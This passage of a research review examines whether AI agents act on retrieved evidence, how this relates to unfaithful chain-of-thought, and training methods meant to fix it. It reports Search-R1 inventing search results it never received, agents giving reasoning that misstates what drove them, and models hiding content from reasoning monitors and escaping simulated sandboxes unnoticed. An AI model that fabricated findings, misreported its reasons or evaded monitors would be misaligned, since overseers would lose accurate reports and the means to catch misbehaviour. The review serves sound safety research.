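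Search-R1 reacted to refusals by searching more and then inventing results. In 72% of the runs where it answered wrongly after refusals, its reasoning included a finding it had never received. After four refusals in a row, for example, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." A plausible reason is that its training rewarded only exact matches with the right answer and never the answer "unknown", though one model isn't enough to establish this.

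Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually answered from memory. Whether this counts as neglect depends on what the user wants. The basic prompt told agents to use the search tool and to answer "unknown" if they could not answer, but it did not forbid answering from memory. After a refusal, Opus was right in nearly half of the runs and wrong about as often, although strict scoring may have counted some correct answers as wrong. A user who wants the best available answer might therefore be glad that it didn't stop, but one who needs an answer supported by a source would want it to stop every time.

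A stricter prompt gives better evidence of neglect. It told agents they must answer "unknown" if the search results contained no supporting evidence. With this prompt and the ordinary tool, Opus answered "unknown" to only 20–21% of the questions and Sonnet to 11–17%. However, the agents had to recognise for themselves that the passages were irrelevant. Combining the strict prompt with a refusal would remove that difficulty, but Chandradevan and colleagues report this combination only for the Qwen models.

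Agents can also trust a search tool's refusals too much. A real tool can only estimate whether its results contain the answer, and an agent that accepts every refusal loses an answer each time the tool refuses by mistake. The researchers tuned a simple detector to make this mistake on at most 5% of answerable practice questions. When Qwen3-8B was searching, the detector caught only 16% of the unanswerable questions from NQ and 37% of those from HotpotQA.

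### Evidence the agent cannot interpret

An agent may also fail to use evidence because it can't work out what the evidence implies. Gogleva and colleagues studied this with 60 artificial organisms, each with 20 genes, three external signals and three observable traits. A hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, disturbs the traits. The agent can raise, lower or block genes and observe the effects, then must name the fault and propose a treatment. The gene names are invented, so the agent can't recall the answer.

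Agents were better at treating the organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty organisms to health but identified the fault in only 55% of them. A treatment can work by compensating for the fault further along the network.

The researchers knew how each network worked, so they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation. Where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one in 91% of sessions, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis. In one session, an agent suspected gene G008 and ran three experiments on it, all of which favoured the true fault over G008. The agent ran another 14 experiments and then blamed G008.

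The 70% failure rate overstates how often agents ignore what they retrieve, because an experiment that rules out one rival explanation may not rule out others. To find where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the records of 43 past sessions, cut off just before the diagnosis. They first supplied two possible causes and the predicted result of every experiment under each cause. The models picked the right cause in 88–100% of cases, even though they had to find the decisive experiment in the full record. When the researchers withheld the predictions, accuracy fell to 51–74%.

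The models could therefore find the decisive result and use it, but often could not work out what each possible cause would have produced. Telling such an agent to pay more attention would probably not help much. When two causes predicted results that differed by less than the measurement noise, the models also often chose the cause whose prediction was closer to the result, instead of recognising that the experiment could not distinguish the two.

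### When neglect is common

Strong prior knowledge is the cause of ignored observations with the best experimental support. Zhang and Li's agents followed far more flips once the researchers hid the gene names, though distrust of the data may explain part of that change. The search-refusal results also fit the prior-knowledge explanation, since the models that knew the most answers were among the least likely to stop, but this is only a correlation across models that differ in many other ways. Zhao and colleagues found that stored experience mattered less for questions of fact, but their evidence has a similar weakness because it compares different tasks.

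The evidence that agents neglect information because it is *unexpected* is weaker than the planted solutions might suggest. Telling agents about solution.sh in advance greatly increased its use, and Singh and colleagues recovered an average of 72% of the lost success by disclosing what they had changed. In both experiments, though, advance notice also gave agents permission or time to plan, so the gains may not come from removing surprise. Engländer and colleagues tested this more directly by putting the solution in README.md, which agents routinely open. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as it used solution.sh.

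Experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that damaging condensed lessons has less effect than damaging raw runs. The experiments don't show that condensing is the reason, because a lesson and a complete run contain different information. Chandradevan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of clarity by varying only the wording of the refusal. On the NQ questions, Haiku answered "unknown" in 25% of runs after a bare code for "no result", 34% after an explanation, and 70% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". The clearest message changed the rates for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 by only a few percentage points.

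Adding a file editor reduced the use of planted solutions in both harnesses and for both models that Engländer and colleagues tested, so this effect also has experimental support. The explanation that agents fall back on habitual tool routines is not based on an experiment. One of the two models never encountered the editor while being fine-tuned on software repairs, but adding the editor still reduced its use of the solution, from 21.5% to 19.0% in Terminus and from 11.1% to 5.4% in SWE-agent. If habit is responsible, the model must have acquired it earlier in its training.

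## How ignored observations relate to unfaithful reasoning

An agent usually writes some reasoning before it acts, and the people supervising it read that reasoning to find out why it acted. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reports what actually drove the decision. For example, if an agent writes that it is issuing a refund because the charge is eligible, but it would have issued the refund even if the charge were ineligible, its reasoning is unfaithful.

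Faithfulness concerns how an agent's decision relates to what it writes, while observation neglect concerns how the decision relates to what it retrieves. An observation can influence a decision through the written reasoning or through computation inside the model that never appears in the text. An agent can therefore ignore an observation and describe its real reasons correctly, or use the observation and give a false account of why it acted.

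### Four combinations

Suppose a lookup returns "eligible" and the agent pays. Four different agents could have made that payment:

| Does the payment depend on the lookup? | What the agent writes | What it does if the lookup returns "not eligible" | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | "The charge is eligible, so I'll refund it." | refuses | none |
| yes | "This is a loyal customer, so I'll refund the charge." | refuses | unfaithful reasoning |
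| no | "The charge is eligible, so I'll refund it." | pays | neglect and unfaithful reasoning |
| no | "This is a loyal customer, so I'll refund the charge." | pays | neglect |

An agent can ignore an observation or misreport the reason for its decision without doing both. Suppose an agent looks up whether a charge is eligible before paying a customer. If it says it paid because the customer is loyal, but would have refused an ineligible charge, it used the lookup and misreported its reason. If it pays every loyal customer whatever the lookup returns, and says so, it ignored the lookup but reported its reason correctly.

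Each written sentence fits two of the agents. Changing the lookup result would distinguish those two, but checking the stated reason requires another experiment, such as changing the customer from a loyal one to a new one. If the agent in the last row also pays new customers, loyalty was not its reason and its reasoning is unfaithful as well.

### Where the patterns found in agents belong

Agents often don't mention an observation, as with most of the planted solutions on AppWorld and SWE-Bench. If the solution had no effect on what the agent did, leaving it out of the reasoning was not unfaithful. But an observation can affect the agent's behavior without being mentioned. Hu and colleagues found skills that changed an answer even though the reasoning didn't credit them. Some of the recoveries after altered tool results may also be cases where the agent used information that its reasoning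 omitted.

Performative use, where an agent credits information that made no difference to its decision, misleads readers the most because the agent's text looks just like that of an agent that used its evidence properly.

What Zhang and Li call noticing without acting is harder to classify. When Opus 5.5 chose the missing PECAM1 as "the only option left", it neglected the gap in the data, but it may have reported its reason accurately. The agents' own ratings also suggest accurate reporting. Zhang and Li found that after withdrawals, only 16% of runs still claimed full support from the data, although most kept the expected answer. By contrast, if an agent wrote "the record is missing, so I can't pay" and then paid, its stated conclusion would contradict its action, so something else must have driven the payment.

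### Omitted influences

Research on unfaithful reasoning began before tool-using agents were common. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The pattern influenced the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length also often used a hint in the prompt without acknowledging it.

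A model's written reasoning may carry the influence of information that it doesn't mention. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied hints that affected a model's answer although the model never reported them. The hints changed the written reasoning in small ways that added up, and this text continued to influence the answer after the researchers removed the hints.

The tests that follow alter the reasoning and check whether the decision changes. They measure whether the reasoning affects the decision, which is not quite the same as whether the reasoning is faithful. Reasoning can affect a decision and still omit the decision's real source, as in *Thought Branches*. An explanation that an agent writes after deciding cannot affect the decision, but it may still be accurate.

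### Contradicting one step of the reasoning

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, replaced the first step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and let the agent continue from there. The agent, based on GPT-4o, answered questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated the similarity S between the original answer a and the new answer a* on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a sensitivity score:

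φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

A score near zero means the contradiction made almost no difference. Khanzadeh counts a violation when the answers are nearly the same even though the replaced step was substantially different.

| Subject | Average φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics and logic | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause global warming. The agent still gave nearly its original answer, with a similarity of 0.97. Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is "theater" and that the model decides from its prior knowledge.

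That conclusion is too strong. The agent regenerated every step after the altered first one, and Khanzadeh notes that in those steps it often spotted the contradiction and returned to its usual view. An agent that writes "that premise is wrong" and then answers from the correction may be reasoning faithfully. The test shows that the answer did not depend on the altered first step, but it may still have depended on the later ones.

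The sample size is also unclear. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but bases the overall violation rate of 76.7% on 30 altered traces. The rates in the table can't all come from those 30, since 96% requires at least 23 science questions and 92% at least 12 general knowledge questions, for a total of at least 35. The contrast between factual questions and mathematics is more useful than the exact figures. Khanzadeh describes no tools, so the experiment tests whether answers depend on the reasoning, not whether they depend on retrieved evidence.

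### Swapping the reasoning between two histories

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested both links in a setting where the agent has to work from its observations. The agent manages three log files and must move every unlocked file to an archive without touching any locked ones. The first observation lists the state of every lock. Later, a background program switches some locks, and the agent is told which file changed but not whether it is now locked. The agent can always work out the current state, but only by combining several observations.

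The researchers turned written reasoning on and off in the same two models. Without it, Qwen3-8B aimed 22.8% of its move and delete commands at locked files. With it, the rate was 1.4% to 2.3%, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it. The prompt contained every observation in all conditions, so the agents that did not reason often failed to act on evidence they had.

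To find out what the reasoning contributed, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that were identical except that a file started out locked in one and unlocked in the other. Nothing later in either history mentioned the lock. The model wrote its reasoning separately for each version. They then swapped the two pieces of reasoning without changing the histories, and recorded the agent's next command. The table shows in how many pairs the agent moved the file.

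| State of the file in the history | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B, 114 pairs | Qwen3.5-9B, 104 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | a locked file | 0 | 0 |
| locked | an unlocked file | 43 | 41 |
| unlocked | an unlocked file | 45 | 41 |
| unlocked | a locked file | at most 2 | at most 2 |

Neither model ever moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning. When given reasoning written for an unlocked file, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Even when the file really was unlocked, the agents often chose some other command, and they moved it in only 45 and 41 pairs, respectively. The swapped reasoning therefore had almost its full possible effect, even though the prompt still contained the observation that the file was locked.

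The experiment shows that the observation affected the move mainly through the reasoning. In normal operation, whether the file is locked determines what the model writes, and what it writes determines the move. When the researchers held the reasoning fixed, changing the observation altered the move in at most two pairs. Nearly all of the observation's effect on the choice of move was therefore indirect, with the reasoning as the mediator. A small direct effect remained, because the history still slightly shifted the probability of the move.

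In a separate test on fixed histories, the content of the reasoning affected how often Qwen3-8B broke the rule. The share of its attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule was 49% without reasoning and 6% with the model's own reasoning. Replacing that reasoning with a row of dots of the same length gave a rate of 47%. Replacing it with an accurate table of every lock lowered the rate only to 32%, so the agent often moved files that the table listed as locked. In its own reasoning, the agent apparently not only restated the facts but also worked out which commands they allowed.

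Old reasoning can cause an agent to neglect a new observation. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 histories in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then told it that the file's lock had switched. When the agent acted without reasoning again, it moved the newly locked file in 10 cases if its old notes had been removed and in 31 if they had been kept. When it had the notes and reasoned again, it moved the file in 21 cases, and in all 21 it had written that the file was unlocked. If the action followed that conclusion, as the swaps suggest, the reasoning truthfully reported a mistaken belief. A check that only compared the reasoning with the action would have missed the error.

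For facts that change, the effect was large in only one of the two models. When the lock had switched once before the decision, swapped reasoning led Qwen3-8B to move the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 with its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 12 of 303 pairs with swapped reasoning and 7 with its own. Both models are small and come from the same developer, and the task is artificial, so the experiment shows that reasoning can carry observations in this way, but not how often it does in larger agents.

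### Measuring how much passes through the reasoning

Researchers with access to a model's internals don't need to rewrite any text to test how much the model relies on its reasoning. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) used activation patching instead.

They ran a model on a question with and without written reasoning. At one layer of the network, they then replaced the internal values at the words of the reasoning with values from the run without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. Call this drop Δr. Because any such interference can disturb a model, they repeated the procedure at the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning, which gives a control drop, Δc. Drops below zero count as zero. The *CoT Mediation Index* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the field's name for written reasoning)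 compares the two:

CMI = max(0, Δr − Δc) / max(Δr + Δc, τ)

The small constant τ stops a tiny denominator from inflating the result, and the researchers set the index to zero when the sum of the two drops is too small to be meaningful. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching random positions lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. An index of 0 means the words of the reasoning mattered no more at that layer than other words did.

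On twenty questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the index averaged across layers was very low for most models. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082. Phi-4 is nearly four times as large, but the researchers describe it as not specially trained to reason, and it scored 0.0065. Qwen3-8B scored 0.0014 and Qwen3-4B scored zero. The index was also close to zero on questions about common misconceptions. On school arithmetic, it tended to be higher for problems that needed several steps.

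A low index does not prove that the model bypassed its reasoning, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge. The model may read the reasoning in its early layers and store the relevant information at other positions. Patching the reasoning text in a later layer would then have no effect, even though the reasoning had already influenced the answer. Averaging over all layers makes this problem worse. The published figures may also contain an error, because phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, which come from different developers, have identical entries in every column.

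### Why answers survive some changes and not others

Qwen3-8B scored almost zero on the mediation index, but in the file task the same model followed swapped reasoning nearly every time it could. *Project Ariadne* also reports many answers that stayed the same after a direct contradiction. Several differences between the experiments can explain these contrasting results.

One factor is whether the model learned the answer in training. Training data can include the causes of global warming, but not whether a particular file in a simulated folder is locked. *Project Ariadne* and *Bypassing the Rationale* both found that models relied more on their reasoning in mathematics than on factual questions, which fits this explanation. Prior knowledge is also the best-supported cause of observation neglect, so the two failures probably have a common cause, because a model that already has an answer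 may need neither the evidence nor the reasoning. This is an inference from separate studies, since neither paper gave the model any tools.

The two studies also differ in whether the model has a chance to recover from the altered reasoning. Khanzadeh changed the first step and let the agent write the rest, whereas Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the whole block of reasoning immediately before the command.

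The result also depends on how much of the reasoning is edited. Mouseli and Moayedi also tried changing only the sentences about the lock, leaving the rest of the reasoning and its plan intact. This altered the move in only one pair, whereas swapping the whole text redirected the agent in about 40. A researcher who had tried only the smaller edit might have wrongly concluded that the reasoning didn't affect the move. The agent seems to follow the conclusion and plan of its reasoning more than any single premise, so contradicting one premise is a weak test.

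### Holding the evidence fixed

Tool-using agents need a test that separates the reasoning from the evidence they retrieved. A 2025 study, *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, is designed for this. It keeps the evidence the same and varies the reasoning, comparing the original text with an edited version and with an answer given without any reasoning. The outcome is *groundedness*, meaning that the evidence supports the final answer. In symbols, with evidence E, original reasoning r and edited reasoning r′, the comparison is

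effect = P(E supports the answer | r, E) − P(E supports the answer | r′, E)

A positive effect would mean that writing those particular steps makes a supported answer more likely, but it would not show that the answer depends on the evidence. The intact tendon file supports PECAM1, so an agent that answers PECAM1 from memory gives a supported answer without using the file. Testing for dependence therefore requires editing the evidence together with the reasoning.

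*Interventional Grounding Audits* examines the earlier part of the chain, from a stated premise to the reasoning. It replaces a term in one premise of a logic problem with a new symbol, reruns the model, and checks which reasoning steps change. A similar test on tool results could show whether an agent's reasoning responds to what it retrieved, and a reasoning swap could then show whether the action responds to the reasoning.

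The same driving model can depend heavily on its written reasoning for one kind of output and only slightly for another. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive a camera image, write some reasoning, and then choose a navigation command. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text that did not match the scene and left the image unchanged, the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, fell from 72.14 to 11.84. When they kept the model's own description of the scene and inverted only the direction words, the score fell to 16.80. Mismatched reasoning had much less effect when the task was to plot a path, raising the average error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

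Reasoning that comes before an action may also stand between the action and the observation. Lin, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on both orders, reasoning first and action first, and then tested the same model each way. They measured the image's contribution by replacing it with a black frame:

image contribution = log P(right action | image) − log P(right action | black frame)

They measured the contribution of the reasoning similarly, by replacing its text with padding.

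| Order | F1 | Image contribution | Reasoning contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then action | 71.71 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Action, then explanation | 74.04 | 1.85 | 0 |

When the model acted before writing its reasoning, it chose slightly better and relied much more directly on the image. In the other order, the image may still have affected the action by shaping the reasoning. But writing the reasoning first raised a weaker driving model's score from 63.73 to 68.89, and a version with better-written reasoning also helped the stronger model a little.

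The value for reasoning in the second row is zero by design, because text that comes after an action cannot have caused it. An explanation written after the action may still be accurate, but no one can test it by altering the text and checking whether the action changes. It also comes too late to help a supervisor stop the action.

### What this means for reading an agent's reasoning

Many developers use a *monitor*, a program that reads an agent's reasoning and flags anything that looks harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this could work. Training rewards reasoning models mainly for their final answers and doesn't directly supervise their reasoning, so the reasoning may contain signs of misbehaviour that a model has learned to keep out of its answers.

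Whether the method works depends on what the supervisor wants to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about process, such as which steps a model took, from questions about influence, meaning why it gave a certain answer. All four refund agents write that they will pay, so a monitor could predict every payment correctly but still couldn't tell which payments depended on the lookup.

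The file task suggests that it is useful for supervisors to compare the reasoning with the observations as well as with the action. In the 21 errors described above, the reasoning matched the action but contradicted the log. A monitor that worked out the lock states for itself could have caught these errors.

Reading models' reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. In March 2026, OpenAI described this reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. By December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

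One of these changes is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. This matters for the reasoning swap because the Qwen models tracked the locks much better when they wrote out their reasoning. A stronger model might combine the same observations internally, act correctly, and leave little for a monitor to read. Nobody appears to have run the swap on such a model.

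Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI measured this only under explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, gives some direct evidence of a decline. It reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

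OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could solve more without written reasoning, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models improve, but they call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) supports that caution, finding that across twelve models, the relationship between control over the reasoning and a monitor's success varied with the kind of control and evaluation.

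Monitoring only agents' actions does not easily replace monitoring their reasoning. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and comes from a pre-release version with safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

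Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less readable, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that problem. But the reward concerns only the link from reasoning to output. A refund agent that always writes "the charge is eligible" before paying, and never writes it before refusing, would have highly informative reasoning even if it had never taken the lookup into account.

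## Whether training and design can make agents use their observations

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The usual score is an *outcome reward*, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. An agent can earn the full reward by settling on an answer from prior knowledge and searching only to confirm it, as Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*.

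### Why a reward for the right answer may not help

Suppose one agent always answers from memory and is right 90% of the time. Another always analyses the data file and is right 80% of the time, whether or not anyone has edited the file. (These numbers are invented.) A *paired reward* pays only if the agent answers correctly on the original data and also follows a flip:

paired reward = 1 if a(E) = c and a(Ef) = c′, otherwise 0

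| Agent | Average outcome reward | Average paired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 0.90 | 0 |
| Analyses the data | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The 0.64 is 0.8 × 0.8, which assumes that the agent's mistakes on the two files are independent. The outcome reward is higher for the agent that ignores the data. If the analysis were also right 90% of the time, both agents would receive the same outcome reward, and training would not favour either.

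The arithmetic of a popular training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), leads to the same problem. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of eight attempts recall the answer, four derive it from the data, and all eight are right. Every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from this task about using data.

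An outcome reward favours using evidence on questions that the model can't answer from memory. Developers could therefore train agents on disguised names or invented data, but an agent might then learn to consult the evidence only when it has no answer of its own. Training by example has not been a reliable alternative, since all three attempts by Engländer and colleagues failed and narrow training sometimes made agents overlook more evidence.

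### Learning to choose between actions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, train a model to compare actions before it learns to produce them. The method, called ACT, has four steps:

1. Take each step of a successful expert run, including the recent history and the current observation.
2. Ask the untrained model for an action at the same point, and discard it if it matches the expert's.
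3. Show the model both actions in random order and let it reason about which is better. It earns 1 for picking the expert's action, and usually 0.1 for another permitted action.
4. Train the model to imitate the expert's actions, and optionally continue with reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld). The first two columns show success rates in per cent and the last shows a score out of 100.

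| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| The same, with extra reinforcement learning | 90.0 | 33.4 | 20.1 |
| ACT, then imitation and reinforcement learning | 96.2 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

The last two rows involve the same number of passes through the training data, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. A second model, Olmo-3-7B, improved by an average of 5.1 points.

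These results measure task success. The study also includes an intervention, but it changes the reasoning rather than the observations. On 400 pairs of household actions, the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model then chose correctly in 2.25% of cases, and the ACT model in 50.75%. Without an inserted argument, the ACT model chose correctly in 86.5% of cases when it wrote its own reasoning and 80.75% when it wrote none.

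The ACT model is clearly harder to dissuade from a good choice, but the experiment never changed the observation, so the result can't show that the choice depends on it. Khanzadeh's test, described earlier, would even count an answer that stays the same despite contradictory reasoning as a sign of unfaithfulness. A better test would keep the two actions fixed and edit the observation so that the other action became the right one. It would also help to test the model with the observation hidden, as Poliak and colleagues did with sentence pairs, because a model may recognise an expert's action by its style.

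### Rewarding reasoning that fits the scene

In driving, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried to reward faithful reasoning directly. Their paper, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studies a model that takes a camera image, describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then plans a path. If the reasoning is faithful, each stage should follow from the one before, so they check five links: scene to description, description to justification, justification to manoeuvre, manoeuvre to path, and justification to path.

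Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled examples of each link as consistent or inconsistent, and the researchers trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to predict those labels. Pinocchio then scored the driving model's attempts during reinforcement learning on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. Leaving out a reward for correct formatting, the objective was

reward = −(path error) + sum over the five links of log P(link is consistent)

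The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one an expert drove, and lower is better.

| Reward | Path error | Description fits the scene | Whole trace consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 | 48.0% | 27.7% |
| Path only | 4.17 | 51.7% | 43.4% |
| Path, plus a judge's comparison with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 76.9% | 57.5% |
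| Path, plus Pinocchio | 4.32 | 69.2% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent traces, but the path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. The rival judge did better on the link from the scene to the description, which matters most for the use of observations. Gemini also graded this test, so the score favours a model trained on Gemini's labels.

As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning. A model can write a consistent account yet compute its path in some other way.

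They also tested whether the models' decisions depended on observations when the edits were of an unfamiliar kind. They used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes, then checked whether each model's reasoning and path both responded appropriately. Both models failed in most scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model succeeded in five (7.6%) and the path-only model in three (4.5%), far too few to establish an improvement. When only the path had to be appropriate, they succeeded in 31.8% and 24.2% of scenes, respectively.

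### Practising with faulty tools

Another approach, borrowed from robotics, is to vary the training conditions so widely that real conditions mostly resemble ones the agent has already seen. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a published method for training a 3-billion-parameter model to call tools, but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with disturbed ones containing typing errors, reworded instructions, duplicate tools or misleading tool descriptions. The study classes typing errors and rewordings as "observation" disturbances, but they affect the user's request and the tool descriptions rather than the results that tools return.

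The researchers deliberately left runtime errors, such as timeouts, out of the training. In the test, the first tool call returned such an error and the model got another turn. These errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 percentage points for the model trained on clean examples and by 23.1 points for the model trained on disturbed examples, so training on disturbed examples made the drop about 27% smaller. Without disturbances, the two models were nearly equally accurate (63.8% and 64.3%).

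Failed runs fell from 808 to 702. Runs in which the model gave up without a second call fell from 380 to about 240, while runs with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462. These changes suggest that the model had become more persistent. Persistence helps when a tool times out, but a model that always repeated its correct call, whatever the error message, would also get a perfect score. The test therefore measures success after an error, not dependence on the content of the error message.

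In *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own errors. When the model makes a bad tool call, a second model writes a realistic error message. The first model then makes several new attempts from that point, and GRPO rewards the better ones. The second model sees the correct call but must not reveal it, and human reviewers judged that 96 of 100 sampled messages followed this rule.

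On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 42.75% with ordinary GRPO to 46.75%. With the same total number of training updates, the gain was 5.0 points in one configuration and 2.4 in another. The model's rate of recovery from errors rose by an average of 5.7 points. It also did better than ordinary GRPO on both TAU-Bench task sets, which use different tools.

One comparison is more relevant to whether agents use their observations. Accuracy was 46.75% after training with specific error messages and 44% after training with the same generic message every time, so the content of the messages evidently helped during training. But the researchers did not change the messages at test time to see whether the trained model's next call would change too. All the errors were also explicit, so the results give little evidence about how the model handles a wrong value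 in the right format.

### Rewarding the difference that evidence makes

A more direct method compares the agent's behaviour with and without the evidence during training and rewards the difference. CIPO, by Guo, Chen and colleagues, does this for search agents.

After each search, the software takes the agent's next turn, meaning its reasoning and its next query, and calculates how likely the model was to write exactly those words. It does so once with the search result visible. It then repeats the calculation while blocking the words of the next turn from drawing on the result, with everything else unchanged. For a turn of m tokens (words or parts of words), the score is

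s = [log P(next turn | result visible) − log P(next turn | result hidden)] / m

Suppose an agent reads that a lake is in Brown County and then searches for the population of Brown County. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the page visible and −2.0 with it hidden, s is 1.5. If the agent had already guessed the county, the two figures might be −0.5 and −0.6, and s would be only 0.1.

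If this score were not divided by m, its average over everything the agent might write next would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. CIPO therefore comes close to rewarding dependence in the counterfactual sense, with a hidden result as the alternative to the real one.

The agent also needs a reason to be right, so CIPO keeps the outcome reward for the final turn. It standardises both kinds of reward separately, because they have different scales, and then gives each turn credit for its own reward and for later ones:

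credit for turn t = rt + γrt+1 + γ²rt+2 + ...

Here r is a standardised reward and γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later turns. The method needs no human labels or additional runs. On seven question sets, three from outside the training domains, CIPO reduced reasoning driven by prior knowledge and beat earlier methods on most sets.

The score has some weaknesses as a training target:

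- Hiding a result is a withdrawal, so the reward never checks whether the agent would follow evidence for a different answer.
- An agent could raise its score by quoting the result at length and then deciding from memory, since quotations are hard to predict when the source is hidden.
- If two searches return the same fact, hiding one changes little, so an agent that used both properly may earn little.
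- A misleading page that changes the agent's mind raises the score as much as a helpful one. Only the outcome reward discourages this.

Rewarding an agent for every change of answer rewards harmful reversals as well as corrections. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) reports that an early version of its training did this with patient records. The harmful reversals offset the corrections, so accuracy did not improve.

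Other methods measure whether the evidence helped. *CARE-3D* (2026), which covers questions about three-dimensional scenes, compares the probability of the right answer when the model has the returned evidence with the probability when it has a placeholder. *TACO* (2026) has the agent answer before and after a tool call, scores both answers, and rewards the improvement. Because the agent also reasons further after the call, the improvement reflects the total effect of using the tool, not only the content of the result. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) similarly tests whether a single decision to look for evidence changed the outcome of the run.

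The table compares four rewards in three situations.

| What happens | Outcome reward | Reward for any change | CIPO's evidence score | TACO's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the result and keeps a right answer | 1 | 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| The result corrects a wrong answer | 1 | 1 | positive | positive |
| The result replaces a right answer with a wrong one | 0 | 1 | positive | negative |

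*DeFacto* (2025) also trains a model to abstain. When the researchers hide the part of an image that contains the evidence, they reward the model for answering "Unknown" and penalize it for guessing. The penalty is larger for a correct guess, because that suggests the model recalled the answer. This training achieves what Zhang and Li achieved with an "insufficient data" option. It suits users who want only supported answers, but it also teaches the model to withhold correct answers it could give from memory.

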